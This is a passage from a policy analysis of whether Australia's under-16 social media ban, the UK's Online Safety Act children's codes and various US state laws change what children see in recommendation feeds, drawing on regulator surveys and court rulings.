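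Section 4A probably still applies, although the instrument that introduced it has ended. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) as no longer in force, with an end date of 12 August 2026. The Register gives no reason for that date, but it probably reflects a routine repeal. Australian law routinely repeals amending instruments after they have changed another instrument, without undoing the change. Section 4A is in the principal rules, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025* (2025), and the compilation of those rules dates from 26 March, the day the amendment began. The Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* guidance also lists account-based recommendation and the logged-in features among the conditions for coverage, and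 there is no sign that the government has abandoned them.

### How many children left?

The regulator's first official figure, in eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, was that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports more than 300,000 additional accounts by March. These counts don't show how many children left, because a child may have accounts on several platforms, or an old one she no longer uses, and may open another after losing the first.

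eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives better evidence. The regulator, working with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, recruited more than 4,000 children and a parent of each in November and December 2025. In March and April 2026 it went back to about a quarter of them, of whom 803 were aged 10 to 15. The share of these children who had their own account on at least one of the ten platforms, and had used it in the past four weeks, fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used any of the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

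Much of the gap between those two falls comes from children who kept watching without an account. The researchers questioned the same children twice, so they could trace individual changes. Of all the children, 13% had an account before the ban and none afterwards. Roughly three in four of that group, or 10% of all the children, still used a platform without an account of their own. Only 3% of all the children had given up an account and used none of the ten platforms in the previous four weeks.

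Based on eSafety's figures for individual platforms, children with accounts had them on an average of 2.6 platforms both before the ban and three months into it.

Other surveys gave different results, partly because they asked different people about different things.

| Who answered | What they reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 803 children aged 10 to 15 | Own account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
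| The same 803 children | Any use in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | Child has an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| 408 adolescents | Use of restricted platforms | – | 85% |

Parents reported a much bigger change. According to EducationHQ, researchers surveyed them about six weeks after the ban began. In their answers, account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3%, a relative drop of 37%, compared with 20% in the survey of children. The parents' survey included younger children, and some children who lost accounts in December may have opened new ones by March.

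Parents may also have been less likely to know about their children's social media use after the ban. Among children who told eSafety they had used social media in the past four weeks, the share with a parent who knew or thought so fell from 76.7% before the ban to 66.7% afterwards. A survey of those parents would therefore have shown a 13% fall in use even if the children's use hadn't changed. This doesn't explain the whole difference, but it is a good reason to trust the children's figures more.

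The 85% comes from a study of 408 adolescents that the *British Medical Journal* published in June 2026. It measured use, so it is comparable to eSafety's 81.5%, and the two figures roughly agree. Reports differ on the participants' ages. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (ABC News, 2026) gives 12 to 17, while *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 12 to 15. The difference matters because 16- and 17-year-olds may lawfully have accounts. eSafety's sample also included 10- and 11-year-olds, who probably use social media less.

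News reports often cite another figure, that seven in ten children remain. *Australia's child social media ban is failing. The Senate delayed the fix* (Stan, 2026) describes this as seven in ten children still being on restricted platforms. As a measure of accounts, the figure makes sense only as a share of the children who already had them. eSafety's survey gives nearly the same number when calculated that way, since 37% of all the children had an account both times, which is 71% of the 52.4% who started with one.

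### Why so many accounts survived

eSafety asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and allowed more than one answer. Half (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The next most common answer, at 37.1%, was that the account already listed an age of 16 or above, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Deliberate workarounds were rarer. About 12% had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's ID, 10.9% had help from a parent, 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one, and 7.4% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location.

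These answers help the ban's defenders. People who predicted that teenagers would get around any age check can't yet claim to have been right, because many teenagers never faced one. eSafety concludes that the conditions the policy depends on are not yet in place. Some caution is sensible, since a child who lied about her age may prefer to blame the platform. But she may also be giving both answers truthfully, because a company has little reason to question an account with a stated age of 19.

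The regulator's inquiries support the same conclusion. For its *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance update*, published in March 2026, eSafety questioned the ten platforms using 23 compulsory information notices. According to Gascoyne and colleagues' account of the findings, some companies had invited children who had already declared themselves under 16 to prove that they were older. Some relied on estimating age from a face, which is more likely to be wrong for people close to 16. Some let children repeat the same check, which gives them a good chance of eventually passing if the check is unreliable. Parents often struggled to find out how to report an underage account.

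eSafety opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to make some enforcement decisions by the middle of 2026. In late May the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told senators that she had seen some improvements, but it was still too early to say whether the platforms were meeting their obligations, FBC News (2026) reports. A month later, after what Kaye (2026), in *Australia vows to bullet-proof ban on social media for under-16s*, calls a steady stream of evidence that the ban had had little impact, the government promised to strengthen it.

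The government's bill would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). The Senate delayed the bill, and then a Senate committee backed it in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October, Wells was telling Bloomberg that the commissioner had her new powers and was using them to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services. As of 20 October, the commissioner had not yet filed the case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

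Reports conflict on whether the maximum fine has risen too. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing Bloomberg, said in October that it had doubled to A$109.2 million. Two weeks later, ABC News still gave A$49.5 million. In September, Information Age had reported that the government was trying to raise the fine, and gave A$109.2 million as the maximum under a separate draft law on a digital duty of care.

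The companies say they are complying. Stanciuc reports that, by Meta's own count in August, it had blocked over 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that probably belonged to under-16s. Meta uses AI to search posts and profiles for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. It also argues that platforms are applying the law inconsistently, and that phone operating systems or app stores should check age once and pass the result to every app. That would shift much of the work to Apple and Google, but Meta is right that consistency matters, because a child who loses an Instagram account can move to any service with a weaker check.

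A High Court ruling could end the ban before anyone learns what it would do if the companies enforced it properly. On 3 November 2026 the court began a two-day hearing of two challenges to the law. The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney-based rights group, argues that the ban takes away young people's implied constitutional freedom of political communication. Reddit bases its challenge on privacy and political expression, and objects to being in the same category as the other platforms. The court had not published a judgment by early December.

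### Where children went instead

Children's use of some other services rose after the ban began. The share using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, BeReal (a photo-sharing app) from 0.2% to 2.2%, Reddit from 6.1% to 9.4%, and Kick (a live-streaming service) from 0.2% to 1.1%. Reddit and Kick are among eSafety's ten restricted platforms, though Pinterest and BeReal aren't, so some of the movement was from one restricted platform to another. The share using TikTok went from 35.8% to 34.6%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Stanciuc cites separate data from August also showing a fall of one percentage point in teenagers' use of TikTok.

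Daily messaging grew more than any other activity, with the share of children who messaged or called people online every day rising from 40.5% before the ban to 52.3% afterwards. Daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%, while the use of AI chatbots and companions did not change significantly. One parent said her daughter had swapped phone numbers with friends before the ban and set up a WhatsApp group. A move to group chats is an improvement as far as ranking is concerned, though it may do nothing about bullying.

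The ban may not have caused these changes. The first survey ran near the end of the school year and the start of the summer holidays, and the second ran during the following school term. How much children message each other varies with the time of year, and new apps come into fashion. The survey had no comparison group of similar children outside the ban. The results for girls also fit poorly with the idea that messaging simply replaced social media, because girls messaged more often but used social media as often as before. Boys reported using social media less often.

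Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which is the clearest warning in the results. The change appeared among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may be hiding their use. One parent wrote that their child had deleted the apps and then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs". Other parents may assume that the law has worked. Publicity before the ban may also have made parents unusually attentive at the time of the first survey, in which case some of the rise is a return to normal.

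A parent who thinks a child is off social media is less likely to ask what she sees there. A child who starts getting posts about self-harm may also be less willing to mention them if she isn't supposed to have the account. Removing accounts wouldn't be enough to solve this, because so many children now watch without one. Supporters of the ban could argue that better age checks would, since a child with no access has nothing to hide, but those checks would also have to stop children from watching without an account.

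### A change in what seems normal

Supporters can find more encouragement in what children believe about each other. The share of children who said most others their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the ban to 74.0% three months in. The share who thought children without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Among parents, the share who agreed that accounts were common in their child's peer group fell from 73.4% to 60.0%, and the share who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. One teenager reported feeling less left out because more friends were now without social media.

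This bears on one of the best arguments for an age limit. If only one family keeps its child off Snapchat, that may cut her off from her friends, so parents who would all prefer to wait can end up giving in. A law can solve that problem by giving everyone the same rule. It may not need perfect enforcement, because waiting becomes easier if enough families believe that others are waiting too.

So far, children's beliefs about their peers' social media use have changed more than actual use. The share of children who thought most of their peers used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while actual use fell by about 4. Use might fall further because of this change in belief, or the belief might fade as children notice that their friends are still online. eSafety suggests that the change in belief may reflect publicity and conversations at school more than experience of losing accounts.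 Parents' fear of their own child being left out, which is close to the centre of the argument, did not change significantly (27.7% before, 28.4% after). Parents' support for the ban also held steady, at about two in three.

After the results came out, the government compared the ban with minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is reasonable as an argument about compliance, since many teenagers drink and few people conclude that the drinking age should go. But the ban doesn't change feeds for people old enough to use them, just as a drinking age doesn't change the alcohol sold to adults.

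### What the evidence leaves out

eSafety found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress after three months. When the researchers asked what the ban had done to them, 65.4% of children said it had had no impact, 19.9% reported a negative one and 11.5% a positive one. Before it began, 43.8% had expected to suffer from it and 19.3% to benefit.

Critics can't conclude much from the lack of change in wellbeing, because so few children left the platforms. Suppose that leaving improved a child's wellbeing by half a standard deviation, about eight times the effect in the adult Facebook experiment. If 3% of children left, the average for all children would rise by 0.015 standard deviations. The smallest change in an average score that eSafety reported as significant was 0.09. The survey therefore had almost no chance of detecting even a large benefit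 to the children who left, unless their leaving also helped those who stayed.

This first follow-up also left out most online harms. It covered problems of control, such as going without sleep or food to stay online, which had changed little. eSafety left questions about other harms and risks for the six-month survey, scheduled for June and July 2026. The results did not appear to be out by early December. The study, described in eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, will follow more than 4,000 children and their families for over two years. With larger samples, eSafety also plans to compare children who kept their accounts with those who no longer have them, which would give much better evidence about the effects of leaving.

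None of this will show what the feeds contain. The study's software tracks phone use for families who agree to it, but it records only general information such as which apps a child opens, when and for how long. If the six-month survey finds that children came across less material about self-harm, the researchers won't be able to tell whether the platforms ranked such posts lower, filtered out more of them or had fewer children watching.

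The same gap makes it hard to tell whether the ban changed ranking for people who stayed. Losing young users could alter the predictions behind everyone's feed, though the effect may be small because 42.1% of children still have accounts. Researchers could have tested this by setting up matching test accounts for 17-year-olds and adults in Australia and in a country without a ban, then comparing recommendations before and after December 2025. It is now too late to collect the earlier data. The companies may have kept records that researchers could use instead. eSafety can now demand internal documents, but it is using that power to build a case about accounts.

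## Did the UK children's codes make feeds safer?

The United Kingdom tried to make feeds safer for children before it decided to keep younger children off them. Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which is separate from the Australian law of the same name, has required companies to protect children from harmful content on services they are likely to use. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and writes codes of practice on how to comply. Some of the measures in these codes apply directly to recommender systems, so they could change what a child sees in a way that a rule about accounts can't. In Ofcom's surveys, though, about as many children came across harmful content after the duties began as before.

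### What the code asks of a recommender

The code for social media is Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services*. A company that adopts the code's measures counts as complying with the related duties. It can take other measures instead, but must keep a record of what it did and how it thinks this meets the duties.

The Act divides harmful content into tiers. "Primary priority content", which companies should prevent children from seeing at all, is pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. "Priority content" includes bullying, hateful and violent material, and dangerous stunts. Ofcom has also identified depressive posts and posts that stigmatise certain bodies as harmful.

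The code's strictest recommender measure, E1, covers the top tier. If a service has a medium or high risk of carrying such content, the company should keep any post that might belong to that tier out of children's feeds unless a moderator reviews and clears it. The standard is demanding, but it applies only to posts the company has reason to suspect from "relevant available information". The company itself identifies that information, and the measure doesn't recommend any particular technology for finding more. A company can therefore miss a lot. In Meta's internal study, existing tools missed nearly all the sensitive content.

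Measure E2 covers the other tiers. It lets the company either exclude a suspect post or give it "a low degree of prominence", and the code doesn't specify how low. A service whose only risk is bullying doesn't have to apply this measure.

Both measures are content constraints, so they share the weakness shown in the earlier worked example. If the provocative post B were priority content and the company demoted it heavily, post C, which is slightly milder and falls just outside the category, would rank first, ahead of the helpful explanation, A.

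The third measure, E3, comes closest to changing the ranking formula. Large services at risk of two or more kinds of harmful content should let children give negative feedback on a recommended post, for example with a "not interested" button. The company should then remove that post from the child's feed and make similar posts less likely to appear. This gives the recommender a stated preference to use, but the code sets no minimum for the reduction in similar posts. If a tap on the button lowered B's score in the worked example from 0.86 to 0.76, the company would appear to have met the measure, and B would still rank above A, which scores 0.30.

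The measure also relies on children to press the button. Ofcom's *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026) found that 15% of 11- to 17-year-olds who had seen harmful content responded with a control of this kind, while 47% ignored the post or scrolled past. But the button can work for those who use it. Two 12-year-olds in Ofcom's *Children’s Online Insights Panel* (2026), a study of 18 children, said that "not interested" had improved their TikTok feeds and reduced the more extreme "sad girl" videos.

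None of the three measures specifies what a recommender should maximise, so a company could adopt them all and keep every positive weight in its formula. The Act may be part of the reason, because it limits some of the duties to content that is risky by its nature "rather than the fact of its dissemination". A sad video that does no harm once, but might as the fiftieth in a row, is hard to cover under that wording. Ofcom has partly dealt with this by naming depressive content as a category that feeds should demote. The limit also doesn't apply to the Act's more general duty to reduce risks through the design of a service, so Ofcom may have more power over ranking than it has used in its code.

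### Who gets the filtered feed

The recommender measures protect every UK user except those the company has confirmed are adults through "highly effective" age assurance, a standard Ofcom defines in its guidance. A company could therefore comply with these measures by filtering everyone's feed without checking anyone's age, but adults would then lose material they may lawfully see. However, under the code, a company that allows these kinds of harmful content on its service and recommends posts there should use highly effective checks to separate adults from children.

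An adult whom an age check mistakes for a child misses some posts. The opposite mistake is more serious, because a 14-year-old classed as 18 gets the adult feed and has no protection from the filter, however well the filter works.

Some platforms infer age from behaviour, which Ofcom doesn't accept as highly effective. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company can infer a child's age only after she has signed up and used the service for a while, so inference can't stop her from joining. The delay should matter less for the filter, because the code treats users as children until a reliable check shows otherwise. The risk is that the company wrongly infers that she is an adult, or treats her as one before it has inferred her age.

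More children now face visible age checks. Ofcom surveyed about 1,000 children aged 8 to 17 with social media profiles in July 2025, just before the duties began, and again in January 2026. The share who remembered a platform asking them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. Many of these checks required only a date of birth. The share who had faced a stronger check, such as a face scan or an ID upload, rose from 10% to 22%. The real figure is probably higher, because platforms can also infer a child's age without the child noticing.

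### Before and after July 2025

Ofcom's main evidence about feeds comes from its Children's Online Safety Tracker, a twice-yearly survey of children recruited through their parents from an online panel. The first round ran in March and April 2025, and the second in November and December, about four months after the duties began. The researchers showed 11- to 17-year-olds a list of 18 to 20 kinds of harmful content and asked which they had seen or heard online in the past four weeks. They then asked most of those who had seen any how they came across one particular kind.

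| What children reported | Who the percentage refers to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on the list | All 11- to 17-year-olds (1,396, then 1,625) | 70% | 73% |
| Primary priority content | The same children | 30% | 31% |
| Came across it while scrolling their feed | Those who had seen harmful content and answered the follow-up (896, then 852) | 37% | 35% |
| Came across it in comments | The same smaller group | 14% | 21% |

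The 35% is a share of the children who saw anything harmful, although news reports such as STV News' *YouTube and TikTok failing to protect children* present it as a share of all 11- to 17-year-olds. Multiplying it by the share who saw anything harmful gives about 26% of all children, both before and after the codes. This is a rough estimate because the follow-up covered only one kind of content per child, and some children will have met another kind in their feeds. The same calculation for comments gives a rise from about 10% to 15%.

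Ofcom recorded a two-point fall in the feed figure, but with samples of this size, the real change could have been anything from a fall of about six points to a small rise. The results for all children are more precise. If the samples can be treated as random, the share seeing primary priority content is unlikely to have dropped by more than about three points.

The 73% figure isn't a very good measure of how well the recommender rules work. Bullying was the most common item on the list, at 62%, and much of it happens between classmates outside feeds. The figure for primary priority content is a better measure because feeds should exclude that content under the code, although some children will have found it in group chats or on other sites.

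A bigger problem is that the tracker doesn't separate children who saw something once from those who saw it repeatedly. Suppose 100 posts promoting self-harm could enter a girl's feed in a month, and the new filter catches 90 of them. She might go from seeing dozens to seeing a few, but both times she would tell Ofcom that she had seen such content in the past four weeks. Repetition is the harm most closely tied to engagement ranking, and the survey would not show even a large improvement in it. Ofcom is considering a question about repeated exposure for later rounds.

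Some other results were more encouraging. The share of children who had seen something inappropriate that made them feel upset, scared or uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. Ofcom suggests that the most extreme content may have become rarer, but warns that children may not remember accurately what they saw or how they felt. But the share who were always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age fell from 81% to 74%, which is hard to reconcile with a safer feed. More children told an adult when they saw something harmful (15%, up from 10%), which may help them but doesn't mean they saw less of it.

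The tracker had no comparison group, and its result could reflect the season, since children may see different things in spring and in the weeks before Christmas. Later evidence makes that explanation less likely. Ofcom's first statutory review, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, found no significant change in the share of children encountering harmful content over the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Those nine months ran from July 2025 to the following spring, and Ofcom had planned to include a third round of the tracker in the review.

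### TikTok and YouTube say their feeds are safe

In March 2026, Ofcom wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube demanding that they urgently strengthen their protections for children, and gave them until the end of April to explain how. Its demands included safer feeds, better enforcement of minimum ages and stronger protection against grooming.

Several companies agreed to changes to tackle grooming, none of which requires them to change how they rank posts. Snapchat said it would stop adult strangers from contacting children by default and introduce highly effective age checks for all its users. Roblox promised to let parents turn off direct chat for under-16s. Meta planned to use AI to detect sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers in Instagram messages.

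Ofcom got much less on feeds. It reported in May that neither TikTok nor YouTube had committed to any significant change in response to its demands, and that both said their feeds were already safe for children. TikTok told STV News that Ofcom had ignored its safety features, and listed a ban on direct messages for under-16s, private accounts by default for teenagers and improved age assurance. The message ban and private accounts have little to do with which videos TikTok recommends. YouTube pointed to its accounts for children and teenagers, which it says offer age-appropriate experiences with extra protections.

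The tracker's results are better for YouTube than for TikTok. Among children who had seen primary priority content, the share naming YouTube as a source fell from 32% to 25%, while the share naming TikTok rose from 35% to 42%. The groups were fairly small (467 children before and 520 after), and a platform's share can change because children use it more or less. Still, among children whose harmful encounter was on TikTok, 57% said it happened in their personalised feed, compared with 24% for YouTube. TikTok would need good evidence of its own to show that its feed was safe despite those answers.

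Ofcom can't determine from children's memories whether feeds have become safer. *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026), by the British Christian charity CARE, reports that the regulator is exploring the use of new inspection powers to check what platforms tell it. Ofcom has also asked Meta, TikTok and YouTube for more details of how they detect harmful content and keep it away from children. *Protecting children online*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that Ofcom has promised to change feeds "by all means necessary", including enforcement.

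On 16 July 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok was protecting children from harmful content as the law requires. The investigation focuses on how TikTok establishes users' ages, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *TikTok's child safety measures* (2026). TikTok said it was confident that it met its obligations. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of revenue.

### Why the figures stayed flat

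Companies may be treating too many children as adults, which would fit Ofcom's focus on age, but that probably doesn't fully explain the flat result. Age checks are weak. Nine in ten children aged 8 to 12 use at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or higher, although some may use YouTube lawfully through a parent-supervised account. But exposure to the worst content didn't fall even though the share of children facing a stronger check than typing in a birth date doubled in six months. Only 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got round an age check in the past year. The TikTok accounts that received posts romanticising suicide in the campaigners' test described earlier were registered to 13-year-olds. That test was too small to prove much about how well TikTok complies in Britain, but it shows that a feed can recommend harmful posts even to an account registered as a child's.

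Weak enforcement probably explains more. The tracker's second round came only four months after the duties began, and Ofcom didn't open its TikTok investigation until they had been in force for almost a year. A company that doesn't expect a penalty can build the cheapest filter it thinks it can defend. If Ofcom fines TikTok, and other companies improve their filters in response, later surveys may show better results.

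Yet enforcement can only make companies do what the rules require. If TikTok adopted every measure in the code, Ofcom would have to treat it as complying with the duties those measures cover, even if its formula still ranked posts by how likely they were to keep each child watching. The code's effect would then depend on how well the filter recognised harmful posts. The ranking objective would matter for this content only if the filter missed some of it, because the objective would then determine where those posts appeared. If a girl lingers on posts about self-harm, an engagement formula may put the ones the filter missed near the top of her feed. A formula based on what she later said was worth her time might rank them so low that she would never scroll to them.

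This third explanation, that an imperfect filter was working against an unchanged ranking objective, fits what is known about how feeds work and how much filters miss. The tracker can't confirm it because Ofcom didn't observe the ranking. The explanation also doesn't readily account for the increase in children seeing harmful content in comments. Companies may have moderated posts more carefully than replies. A ranking formula that rewards comments could also have sent children to posts with angrier threads, but there is no direct evidence for either possibility.

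Ofcom could find out more by running test accounts, as it already does for some of its research. If platforms had accepted the accounts as belonging to 15-year-olds, weak age checks couldn't explain any harmful posts the accounts received. Ofcom could have some accounts linger on borderline posts and others skip them, then compare how much harmful content each group received. A large gap would suggest that the ranking was amplifying what the filter missed. Repeating the test after a fine would show how much difference enforcement makes.

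### From filters to a ban

While Ofcom was pressing the companies, the government was consulting on whether to go further. The options included a minimum age for social media, restrictions on addictive design features, and more support for parents. In June 2026, ministers announced plans to require social media services to use highly effective age assurance to keep out under-16s. Ofcom expected the restrictions to come into force in 2027.

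The government's month-long pilots give only limited support for this choice. An overnight curfew helped sleep most consistently, but the pilots, like the adult experiments, couldn't show what would happen if a whole class left social media together. The curfew also didn't test whether a different feed would have helped.

The experience with the codes arguably makes a better case for a ban. Ofcom asked two of the most popular platforms among British children to make their feeds safer, and they replied that no significant change was necessary. A parent could reasonably conclude that a 13-year-old should stay off the platforms until the regulator can get them a safe feed. But the same companies would have to carry out the ban. In its July report, Ofcom said that social media companies had failed to enforce their existing minimum ages properly and would need to do better for any ban to work.

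Britain has some advantages over Australia in enforcing its ban. Weak or missing age checks let many Australian children keep their accounts, whereas Ofcom has already ruled out age inference for the British ban, which hasn't started yet. Ofcom has also warned that some existing ways to prove someone is 18, such as credit card checks, won't work for 16- and 17-year-olds. It wants app stores, phone makers and operating systems to add further protection, because no single method stops every child.

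On 29 October, Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), which it had promised Parliament for the debate. At that point, the government and Parliament had not yet decided how the ban would work in practice, according to the list of updates accompanying Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

Many teenagers will still depend on the children's codes, however the age limit is designed. A 16-year-old who may lawfully use Instagram will be a child under the Online Safety Act for two more years, so the rules on harmful posts in her feed will still apply. They should also apply to a 14-year-old who wrongly passes the new check for age 16, because passing it doesn't show that she is 18. But if a company treats everyone who passes as an adult, she will also lose the filter on harmful posts.

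## What do US state laws restrict: the child, the app or the feed?

American states would find it hard to copy the British codes, because the First Amendment limits a government's power to tell companies which lawful posts to demote. A 2023 Texas law required platforms to filter some harmful material out of what known minors see, but a federal judge blocked that requirement in 2024. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled on the case in July 2026. In October the full court withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case (order in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, 2026).

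Most state laws restrict who may open an account, which apps a child may download, how long she may scroll, or what data a feed may use, rather than the content of posts. Only the limits on data directly affect how a feed selects posts, and a company subject to them can still choose what its ranking maximises. The table gives each law's latest reported status before December 2026.

| Law | What it restricts | Latest position |
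|---|---|---|
| Florida HB 3 | Accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Florida can enforce it; the case continues |
| Georgia SB 351 | Accounts under 16 without consent; targeted ads | An appeals court rejected the challenge in October 2026 |
| Ohio's consent law | Use under 16 without consent | An appeals court revived it in June 2026 |
| Mississippi HB 1126 | Accounts under 18 without consent | An appeals court let it operate from July 2025 |
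| Utah's 2024 social media law | Minors' settings and app features | A judge blocked it in September 2024 |
| App store laws in Utah and Texas | Minors' downloads without consent | Utah passed its law in 2025; Texas can enforce its own |
| Virginia SB 854 | More than one hour a day under 16 | A judge blocked it in February 2026 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds under 18 without consent | It starts on 25 January 2027 |
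| California SB 976 | Personalised feeds under 18 without consent | California can enforce it; an appeal is pending |

### Accounts and parental consent

Florida's law, *Social media use for minors* (Florida Senate, 2024), bars children under 14 from holding accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 or 15. A company must also close any account that it treats as belonging to a child under 14 when it targets posts or advertisements, so it can't choose a girl's videos based on a guess that she is 12 while claiming not to know her age. The state can seek up to $50,000 per violation. If a court blocks the consent option for 14- and 15-year-olds, the law bans their accounts outright.

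The law counts anyone the platform tracks with a unique identifier as an account holder, so it may cover some of the logged-out viewing that Australia's ban permits.

Florida also has an unusual test for which platforms are covered. A platform is covered only if it lets users post or view each other's posts, uses algorithms that select content from user data, and has at least one "addictive feature" from a list that includes endless scrolling, autoplay and public like counts. At least 10% of its daily users under 16 must also average two hours or more on the platform on the days they use it.

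This lets companies avoid coverage in a way that Australia's law does not. Suppose 200,000 Americans under 16 use an app almost every day, and 24,000 of them average two hours or more a day. The law would cover that app. If a new ranking objective cut the number of heavy users to 19,000, the app would no longer be covered, even if its feed were still personalised. But the test counts users across the whole country, so the company would have to reduce teenagers' use in every state to keep its youngest users in one. It could also avoid coverage by locking teenagers out after 115 minutes a day, without changing how it ranks posts.

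The design of this test helped Florida in court. Judges apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to laws that single out speech for its content. A content-neutral law need only advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. On 14 October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida and Georgia, held that HB 3 was probably content-neutral and would probably meet this lower standard. The judges noted that the law covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with addictive features, according to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026).

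Utah had less success with a 2024 law that required age checks and, on minors' accounts, private settings and an end to autoplay and endless scrolling. The judge who blocked it reasoned that the law was content-based because it defined social media by its social content. A legislator who reads both rulings would probably define platforms by hours of use and features instead.

Critics object that an account ban is a ban on speech, however the law defines a platform. When the Eleventh Circuit first let Florida enforce its law in November 2025, Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, calling the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face" and adding that adults would have to identify themselves too, CBS News reported. The Sixth Circuit rejected that kind of objection in June 2026, when it ruled that Ohio could require parental consent for under-16s, as Stan reports in *US court rules Ohio can restrict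 children's use of social media* (2026). NetChoice, the trade group behind most of these challenges, plans to take the Ohio case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

An early court victory may not mean that a state's law will survive, as Mississippi's case shows. AEI's *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* notes that the Fifth Circuit gave no reasons when it let Mississippi enforce its law in July 2025. The Supreme Court left that decision in place the next month, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

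Georgia won largely because of how NetChoice argued its case. NetChoice brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than its effect on one company, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The judges said it hadn't even supplied a full list of its members that the law covered, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). A single company with evidence about its own service might still win.

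The same law limits the personal data that platforms can use to target advertisements at under-16s. If those users' attention earns less, a company has less reason to maximise it. NetChoice argued that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, barred this restriction. The court disagreed because the restriction applies to what the platform itself does.

### App stores and daily limits

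In March 2025, Utah passed the first law requiring app stores to check users' ages, and Texas followed within months. Under the Texas law, Apple and Google must determine each user's age group, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for each download or purchase. They must also tell the app's developer the user's age group. Cobler and Nguyen report in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (2026) that a federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, but the Fifth Circuit unblocked it in May 2026. In July, the Supreme Court let it stay in effect while the litigation continues.

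This is roughly the system that Meta wanted in Australia, and it could help with the weak age checks there and in Britain. A platform that receives a reliable signal that a user is 13 can't plausibly treat her as 19. But the signal doesn't oblige the platform to rank posts differently for her. Her parent can only approve or refuse the whole app, so allowing the group chats means allowing the feed as well. She may also be able to open the same service in a web browser, which the app store doesn't control.

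Virginia's law sets a default limit of one hour a day on each platform for under-16s, to limit how much of the feed they see. A parent can raise or lower the limit. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and a judge blocked it on 27 February, according to Kalau's *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (2026). In August, a divided appeals court refused to let Virginia enforce it during the appeal. At the October hearing, one judge complained of the law's "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

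A daily limit could change the company's incentives slightly. Once a girl has used up her hour, a more gripping post can't keep her on the app any longer that day. But the company would still want her to use the full hour and come back tomorrow, and its formula would still determine which posts she sees in that hour.

### What New York and California count as an addictive feed

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, regulate the feed more directly. They define an "addictive feed" in nearly the same way, as one that shows several pieces of media that users have posted or shared, and recommends, selects or prioritises them using information associated with the user or the user's device. California's definition also covers information the user has provided. A company may give such a feed to a minor only with a parent's verifiable consent.

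The exceptions allow a fair amount of selection. A company can use information that it doesn't persistently link to the user, unless that information concerns her reactions to earlier posts. It can follow her privacy and accessibility settings, answer a search, deliver private messages and show the next item in a series by the same creator, although California doesn't allow that item to play automatically. It can also show posts from accounts she has chosen to follow, if it doesn't use other information about her to rank them.

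Neither law requires a chronological feed or restricts the weights in a ranking formula. In the earlier worked example, a like had a weight of 1 and a comment had a weight of 10. Suppose the company can no longer predict how a particular 15-year-old will react, so it uses averages for all users instead. Post A, the helpful explanation, gets likes from 10% of the people who see it and comments from 1%, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B, the provocation, gets likes from 6% and comments from 5%, so it scores 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.56. Post B still ranks first, which both laws allow.

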